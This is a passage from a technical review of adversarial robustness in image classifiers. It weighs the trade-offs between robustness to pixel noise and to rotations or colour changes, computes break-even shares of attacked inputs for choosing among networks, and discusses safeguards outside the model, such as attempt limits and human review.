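| Rotation, then both gradually harder | 66.58 | 37.16 | 63.04 |

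The networks trained for one kind of change give little evidence of a trade-off. Noise training lowered accuracy on rotated pictures by less than a percentage point compared with ordinary training. Rotation training couldn't lower noise robustness much, because the ordinary network had almost none. At a smaller noise budget of 2/255, where the networks had some noise robustness, Kamath and colleagues found that training on wider rotations progressively reduced it.

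The loss is clearer when a network is trained on one kind after the other. A network that scored 44.88% under noise fell to zero after rotation training. In the opposite order, noise training erased nearly all the gain from rotation training. Developers therefore can't assume that a noise-trained network will keep its defence against noise after they retrain it on rotated pictures.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, offer an explanation for this forgetting. A second round of training moves the network's parameters in whatever direction helps against the new attack. A short move may improve average robustness if that direction also reduces the average loss over both attacks, but a long one can overshoot. They derived a safe limit on the length of the move:

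length < 2 · G · cos ψ / λ.

Here G is the size of the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the new attack, and λ measures how sharply the average loss curves. If the two gradients are nearly at right angles, cos ψ is close to zero and almost no move is safe. The formula is an approximation that holds only near the starting point, so a developer can't use it to plan a whole training run.

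Training for both kinds of robustness together prevents the forgetting but greatly reduces accuracy. The jointly trained network scored 12 points lower under noise and 30 points lower under rotation than networks trained for one kind, and its clean accuracy fell to 54.60%.

Kamath and colleagues recovered part of this loss by making the task harder in stages. Their method, CuSP, randomly rotates each training picture and then computes adversarial noise for the rotated picture.

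1. Start with rotations of up to 120 degrees and a noise budget of 2/255.
2. When the training program first reduces the size of its parameter updates, raise the limits to 150 degrees and 4/255.
3. At the next reduction, raise them to 180 degrees and 8/255.

Starting this schedule from a rotation-trained network gave the best balance. Its accuracy was higher than that of plain joint training by 12 points on clean images, 4 under noise and 9 under rotation. Most of the improvement on clean images and under rotation came from raising the noise budget gradually. The network still reached 62.17% accuracy on clean images and 61.07% under rotation when training used rotations of up to 180 degrees from the start and only the noise budget increased.

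Plain joint training had not reached a fundamental limit, since the gains came with the same network design and the same final requirements. But even with the best schedule, accuracy was about 8 points lower under noise than with noise training, and about 21 points lower under rotation than with rotation training.

### Limited rotations and small warps

Part of that loss comes from requiring robustness to rotation by any angle. In Kamath's experiments, rotation training without adversarial noise lowered clean accuracy by nearly 8 points. Most photographs of cars and horses are upright, so a network that must also recognise them upside down loses information that usually helps.

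Rowe and colleagues limited the rotations and shifts and found a much smaller conflict. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that rewards correct labels on the original pictures and penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and attacked versions. To train against both kinds of change, they used a method from Tramèr and Boneh that computes one noise pattern and one rotation for each picture and trains on whichever has the larger effect.

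The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. The noise attack was a stronger adaptive version of AutoAttack, and a grid search found the worst rotation and shift. In the last column, the attacker rotated and shifted the picture and then added noise.

| Trained against | Clean | Noise | Rotation and shift | Both on one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.68 | 0.00 | 25.94 | 0.00 |
| Rotation and shift | 94.91 | 0.00 | 81.98 | 0.00 |
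| Noise | 84.92 | 53.01 | 18.51 | 3.52 |
| The worse of the two | 84.72 | 50.66 | 77.39 | 14.25 |
| Each separately and both combined, at random | 83.65 | 49.45 | 76.01 | 35.33 |

Training on the worse of the two changes lowered accuracy under noise by only 2.35 points compared with training on noise alone. It raised accuracy under rotation and shift by almost 59 points and barely affected clean accuracy. The noise-trained network came from other researchers, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. When Rowe and colleagues trained all the networks themselves with less weight on robustness, accuracy under noise was 3.3 points lower and clean accuracy again stayed about the same.

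This is the best evidence that a developer can add robustness to limited rotations while losing little robustness to noise. But a network that withstands rotations and noise separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Accuracy fell to 14.25% under the combined attack. Adding combined examples to the training data raised it to 35.33%, still about 14 points below the same network's accuracy under noise alone.

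Other spatial changes may not conflict with noise robustness. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) trained several networks against increasingly strong PGD attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the object photographs of Caltech-256. As noise robustness increased, robustness to rotation and shift tended to fall, but robustness to small local warps rose steadily.

They attribute the difference to noise-trained networks relying more on an object's overall shape and less on its texture. A local warp mainly disturbs texture, while a rotation changes the position and orientation of the whole shape. This explanation rests largely on maps of which pixels most affected each network's output, so it is less certain than the measured pattern.

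### Training against many attacks at once

Wang and colleagues tested whether joint training still works with a wider range of changes. They used ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise and 18 other attacks, such as fog, snow, blur, hue shifts and warps. They started from networks that were already somewhat robust to noise.

In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, a noise-robust network was trained briefly against one attack at a time. Training on noise improved robustness to most of the semantic attacks, but training on a semantic attack usually reduced robustness to noise. Added up over all the attacks, the losses in robustness exceeded the gains.

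Mixing the attacks avoided this. The simplest method picks an attack at random for each training step. Wang and colleagues' method, CAS, more often picks attacks that have recently improved robustness both to those same attacks and to others, while still using those it has picked less often. A much slower method computes every attack at every step and averages the results. The results below are percentages on CIFAR-10, and the training times are averages over three datasets.

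| Method | Clean | Average under noise | Average under other attacks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 82.90 | 31.13 | 35.88 | – |
| Random choice | 84.62 | 53.81 | 49.00 | 40 minutes |
| CAS | 85.26 | 52.91 | 50.67 | 40 minutes |
| Every attack at each step | 84.56 | 53.47 | 49.46 | 13 hours |

All three methods improved every average, including clean accuracy. CAS did slightly better than random choice on clean images and semantic attacks and slightly worse on noise, so most of the benefit came from mixing the attacks rather than from how CAS chose them.

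These averages don't rule out a trade-off. The starting network had trained only on ℓ∞ noise, so it had much more room to improve against ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise. Its accuracy against ℓ∞ noise could have fallen while the noise average rose by more than 20 points. When Wang and colleagues added more semantic attacks to the training mix, the overall average improved but noise robustness declined slightly and steadily.

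Robustness to strong colour changes seems harder to combine with robustness to noise. Xie and colleagues compared joint methods on CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ noise and a colour attack called ACE. Training on noise alone gave 25.5% accuracy under noise.

| Joint method | ℓ∞ noise | Colour attack | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| MNG | 4.7 | 30.3 | 17.5 |
| TaFD | 13.6 | 37.4 | 25.5 |

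RAMP preserved noise robustness but almost completely failed under the colour attack, while MNG did nearly the reverse. Xie and colleagues designed TaFD to separate the two tasks inside the network. Noise mostly changes fine detail and colour shifts mostly change broad areas, so a small classifier predicts the type of attack from the picture's frequencies. The main network then processes the picture with a set of parameters trained for that type.

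TaFD had the best mean, but its accuracy under noise was little more than half that of noise training alone. It also depends on sending each picture to a single set of parameters. If an attacker shifted the colours and added noise to the same picture, whichever set was used would have to handle a change it was not specialised for.

### Data, network size and training

Some conflicts are unavoidable for any network, such as when the noise budget is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8. An attacker may also be able to reverse features that a classifier needs for its last few percentage points of accuracy. The proofs show that conflicts like these exist, but not that robustness to rotation conflicts severely with robustness to faint noise on ordinary photographs.

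Collecting more pictures of the same kind may not remove the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that training on adversarial noise could improve clean accuracy when training pictures were scarce, particularly on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. In their artificial task, the trade-off remains even with unlimited data because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. Data with more reliable features would help, since the trade-off in that task disappears if the strong feature is always right.

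At least some of the measured loss comes from the training methods. Kamath's gradual schedule improved all three scores without changing the network, and Rowe's mixed training more than doubled accuracy under the combined attack while lowering other scores by about one point. Either result shows that the simpler methods had not reached the best possible balance.

The effect of network size is less clear. Kamath used VGG-16 and Wang used an 18-layer network, and no network in Rowe's CIFAR-10 tests exceeded 54% accuracy under the adaptive noise attack. The strongest CIFAR-10 defence on RobustBench is far more robust to noise and about as accurate on clean pictures as an ordinary network, so larger networks and better training have eased the conflict between noise robustness and clean accuracy. To find out if the same holds for rotation and colour, researchers could train one copy of that network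 further on noise alone and another on noise and semantic changes together, then compare the two under the same attacks.

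## How to weigh the two for a given system

No network so far withstands both kinds of change fully, so a developer has to choose among imperfect ones. The best choice depends on what the system will receive. Let c, s and n be the shares of inputs that are clean, semantically changed and attacked with noise. The three shares add up to 1, and

expected accuracy = c × clean accuracy + s × accuracy on semantic changes + n × accuracy under noise.

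### When a noise defence pays for itself

The threshold for adversarial logit pairing is a simple case that leaves out semantic changes. The defence is worth using only if the frequency of attacks is at least 7.1%. Gilmer and colleagues took this figure from a chart of three ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). The defence penalises a network for giving different output scores to a picture and its attacked version. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* reported 27.9% accuracy under attack with the defence, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

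The third network, which had standard adversarial training, was more accurate than the ordinary network under attack and more accurate than the logit-pairing network on clean pictures. But it was never the best choice, because its accuracy under attack was only 3.9%. Whenever attacks are common enough for it to beat the ordinary network, the logit-pairing network beats both. A developer should therefore compare all the available networks at once.

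A break-even share is reliable only if the accuracy scores used to calculate it are. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD on the released network for up to 1,000 steps instead of ten, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. If the defence lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy under attack by at most 0.6 points, attacks would have to make up at least about 77% of inputs for the defence to break even. Kannan's group replied that its published results came from other, unreleased networks. The 0.6% is therefore the relevant figure for anyone who downloaded the defence, but it doesn't directly refute the published 27.9%.

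### Three networks and six mixes of inputs

Semantic changes can shift the break-even point a long way. Three CIFAR-10 networks from Kamath and colleagues are an example. The jointly trained network used their best schedule.

| Network | Clean | Rotated | PGD noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation-trained | 85.00 | 83.78 | 0.00 |
| Noise-trained | 80.08 | 33.07 | 44.88 |
| Jointly trained | 66.58 | 63.04 | 37.16 |

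Suppose 60% of inputs are clean, 20% rotated and 20% attacked. The noise-trained network's expected accuracy is 0.6 × 80.08 + 0.2 × 33.07 + 0.2 × 44.88, or 63.6%. The same sum for other mixes gives these percentages:

| Rotated | Attacked | Rotation-trained | Noise-trained | Jointly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 65.1 |
| 0 | 20 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 60.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 67.8 | 63.6 | 60.0 |
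| 20 | 40 | 50.8 | 56.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 67.4 | 49.5 | 58.9 |
| 50 | 40 | 50.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 |

With no rotated inputs, the noise-trained network does better than the rotation-trained one when more than about 9.9% of inputs are attacked. With 20% rotated, that threshold rises to about 28%. With half rotated, the joint network is the best of the three once more than about 35% of inputs are attacked. It loses so much accuracy on clean inputs that it isn't the best in any mix unless at least a third of inputs are attacked.

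A developer who expects no rotated pictures wouldn't train on rotations. The ordinary network from the same experiments scored 92.89% on clean pictures and almost 0% under adversarial noise. For that developer, noise training gives higher overall accuracy than the ordinary network only when more than about 22% of inputs are attacked. If there are no attacks, rotation training gives higher overall accuracy than the ordinary network when more than about 14% of pictures are rotated.

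These figures illustrate the method and shouldn't guide a real purchase. The networks are small, the rotations are random turns of up to 180 degrees, and a stronger attack than PGD would lower the noise scores. Better defences also change the result. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison scores 93.6% on clean pictures and 75.28% under AutoAttack. If an undefended network of the same size reached 97% on clean pictures, the defence would raise overall accuracy once attacks made up more than about 4% of inputs.

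The share of attacks is the hardest number to obtain because incident records are too sparse. A developer can calculate the break-even share first and then only has to judge whether the real share is likely to be above or below it.

### An attacker who picks the more harmful change

The calculation so far treats the mix of inputs as fixed, like the weather. An attacker who can both rotate a picture and add noise will use whichever works better. Each network's score on attacked inputs is then the lower of its two scores:

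- rotation-trained: 0.00
- noise-trained: 33.07
- jointly trained: 37.16.

The ranking reverses on clean images. The rotation-trained network performs best of the three on them but is useless against this attacker, who doesn't use the rotations it handles well.

Even these scores overstate robustness. They were measured with the same kind of change applied to every picture, but an attacker could use whichever kind works on each one. Suppose a network classifies 60% of pictures correctly under rotation and 60% under noise. Against this attacker, its accuracy is still 60% if it fails on the same pictures both times, but only 20% if it fails on different ones. The rotations in Kamath's test were also random, whereas an attacker would search for harmful ones.

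Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured accuracy against an attacker who chooses either noise or rotation for each picture. They consider this more natural for security than an average over attacks. Their noise budget was 4/255, and they searched rotations of up to 30 degrees with small shifts. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise was 71.0% accurate under noise alone but 8.7% when the attacker could choose. A network trained jointly on noise and rotations was 65.7% accurate against the same attacker. Joint training looks much better under this test than in most rows of the table above, partly because the rotations were limited.

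The attacker can also combine the changes. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the allowed rotation and part of the allowed noise on the same picture, the joint network's accuracy fell to 56.0%. Rowe and colleagues object that this still limits the attacker unreasonably, since an attacker who rotates a picture doesn't have to use less noise.

Running two specialised networks also fails against combined attacks. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotated CIFAR-10 pictures have black corners, so a program could send those to a network trained on rotations and the rest to one trained on noise. This would give the best possible average result against attackers who use one type of change at a time. But if an attacker rotated a picture slightly and then added noise, the program would send it to the rotation-trained network, which had no resistance to noise in their tests.

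### Errors that cost more than others

Expected accuracy counts every error equally. Gilmer and colleagues note that designers of spam filters already weight errors differently, because losing an important email is worse than letting one advertisement through. A developer can do the same by multiplying the rate of each type of error by the harm it causes and choosing the network with the lowest total.

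Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out a version for clean and attacked inputs. Let A be the ordinary network's accuracy, p the share of attacks, and k the cost of an error under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Rearranging their equation, a robust network is worth using if it gives up less accuracy than

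A · p · k / (1 − p + p · k).

If A is 95%, p is 1% and all errors cost the same, the limit is 0.95 points, so the robust network must be at least 94.05% accurate. If an error under attack costs ten times as much, the limit rises to about 8.7 points. Raff's group uses loans as an example of such a difference in cost. A borrower whom the model should have refused may still repay, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

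The formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary network succeeds and that attacks have no effect on the robust one. The second assumption greatly overstates how well noise defences work. Kamath's noise-trained network loses about 35 points of accuracy under noise, so to be worth using, a real defence must reduce accuracy elsewhere by less than the formula allows.

A robust network also has to recover its extra training costs. If it loses half a point of accuracy in the example with equal costs, it prevents 0.45 errors per hundred predictions. If each error costs $1 and the extra training costs $50,000, the network has to make about 11 million predictions to break even.

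### Safeguards outside the model

Raff's and Gilmer's groups both consider whether a developer should spend the money on something other than model robustness. Raff and colleagues go further and recommend that most companies hold off on building robust models, because other parts of a system can often reduce the risk at lower cost. Their argument is mainly about noise, but a limit on uploads or a second check by a person can also catch a rotated picture.

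They suggest several ways to make evasion harder:

- require a credit card or some other proof of identity before anyone can use the model
- add rules written by people that an attacker would have to satisfy as well
- retrain the model regularly, so that attacks computed against the old version work less well
- have people carefully check a random sample of the model's answers.

The last measure also helps with the calculation. Every successful attack produces a wrong answer, so reviewers can count it as an error without seeing the noise. If they find errors in 4% of a large random sample, successful attacks can't account for much more than 4% of inputs. The check will probably miss an attack that happens once a year, however much harm it does.

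*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that research has neglected such measures because it usually tests a model in isolation. All 31 evasion defences in a widely available IBM toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs. But an attacker who probes a model with many altered pictures behaves very differently from a normal user, and the paper shows that simple detection methods could stop existing attacks during this probing.

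Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, reached a similar view after examining deployed systems with millions of users. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with full knowledge of the software and the models. Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Since perfect security is usually impossible, they aim to make attacks not worthwhile.

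### What the case studies support

Raff and colleagues examined eight incidents and demonstrations, mostly from a public list of attacks on AI systems, and asked what would have prevented each. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff's group would have required people to register in person and sign with a cryptographic key. Neither kind of robustness would have helped much, because the face shown to the system did look like the person the criminals were impersonating.

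Another case was a hat with a printed pattern that disrupts face recognition. The pattern worked much less well on other recognition models, and a guard might notice anyone wearing it. In a third case, researchers fooled the antivirus program Cylance by taking text from trusted files and adding it to malware. The company had shipped the program to home users, so anyone could reverse-engineer it. For this case, Raff's group concluded that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

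The eight cases support the claim that a safeguard is sometimes better than a robust model, but they can't show how often. Raff's group judged what would have worked without testing it. They also left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, and so most of the crude visible tricks that phishers use. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a system needs semantic robustness.

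A stronger objection is that safeguards often depend on the model they are supposed to protect. In the Gmail attack, Nasr and colleagues got around several layers of scanning by fooling a single network. Its developers had said they did not design it to resist attacks, and Google responded by making the network more robust. Nasr's group argues that such a model only needs to be robust enough that it is no longer the easiest part of the system to attack.

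Evtimov and colleagues found that many weaknesses came from how programs combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. Detection of suspicious queries can also miss an attacker who computes noise on a copy of the model, or on a similar one, because that attacker may need to submit only one picture.

Raff and colleagues accept that some organisations need robust models now. They name governments, banks and other targets that offer attackers large rewards, and companies whose models many customers build into their own products. They also expect computed attacks to become the easiest option eventually if companies defend only against other kinds of attack.

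### A vehicle camera and an upload filter

Rain, glare and odd angles affect a car's camera every day, while a noise attacker has to alter something in front of the lens. Suppose 30% of the camera's pictures contain a semantic change, represented here by rotation, and one in 10,000 contains adversarial noise. The rotation-trained network from the example then has an expected accuracy of 84.6%, and the noise-trained one 66.0%. An error under attack would have to do more than 4,000 times as much harm as any other error to make the noise-trained network the better choice.

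The car's safeguards also work better against attackers than against weather. Evtimov's group found that a physical adversarial object fools a network in some frames of a video but not in others, so a program can treat changing answers as a warning. Glare may produce the same wrong answer for many frames in a row. A second type of sensor would help with both, although an attacker can also fool depth sensors with specially shaped objects. Semantic robustness should therefore come first for the camera's classifier.

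Someone who uploads a banned picture to a website can rotate it, add noise or do both. Suppose 2% of uploads come from such people and the rest are clean, and each attacker picks whichever change is more likely to fool the network. If all errors are equally harmful, Kamath's ordinary network is the best choice, even though it stops almost none of the attackers. The noise-trained network becomes better when a missed attack does about 19 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The joint network becomes better at a ratio of about 160, though a lower ratio would probably be enough if the attackers searched for the worst rotation.

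A website that removes holiday photographs by mistake can restore them on appeal, but publishing abusive pictures may do lasting harm. A ratio of 19 is therefore plausible for some kinds of banned content, and a filter for that content needs some robustness to noise as well as to visible changes.

Robustness to adversarial noise is more valuable when a system limits the number of attempts. If a website's filter stops 75% of pictures altered with such noise and each attempt is independent, an uploader with three attempts has a 58% chance of getting at least one through. If the website bans the account after the first failure, the chance falls to 25%, as long as the uploader can't easily open a new account. But if the noise fools the filter every time, the ban doesn't help because the first upload succeeds.
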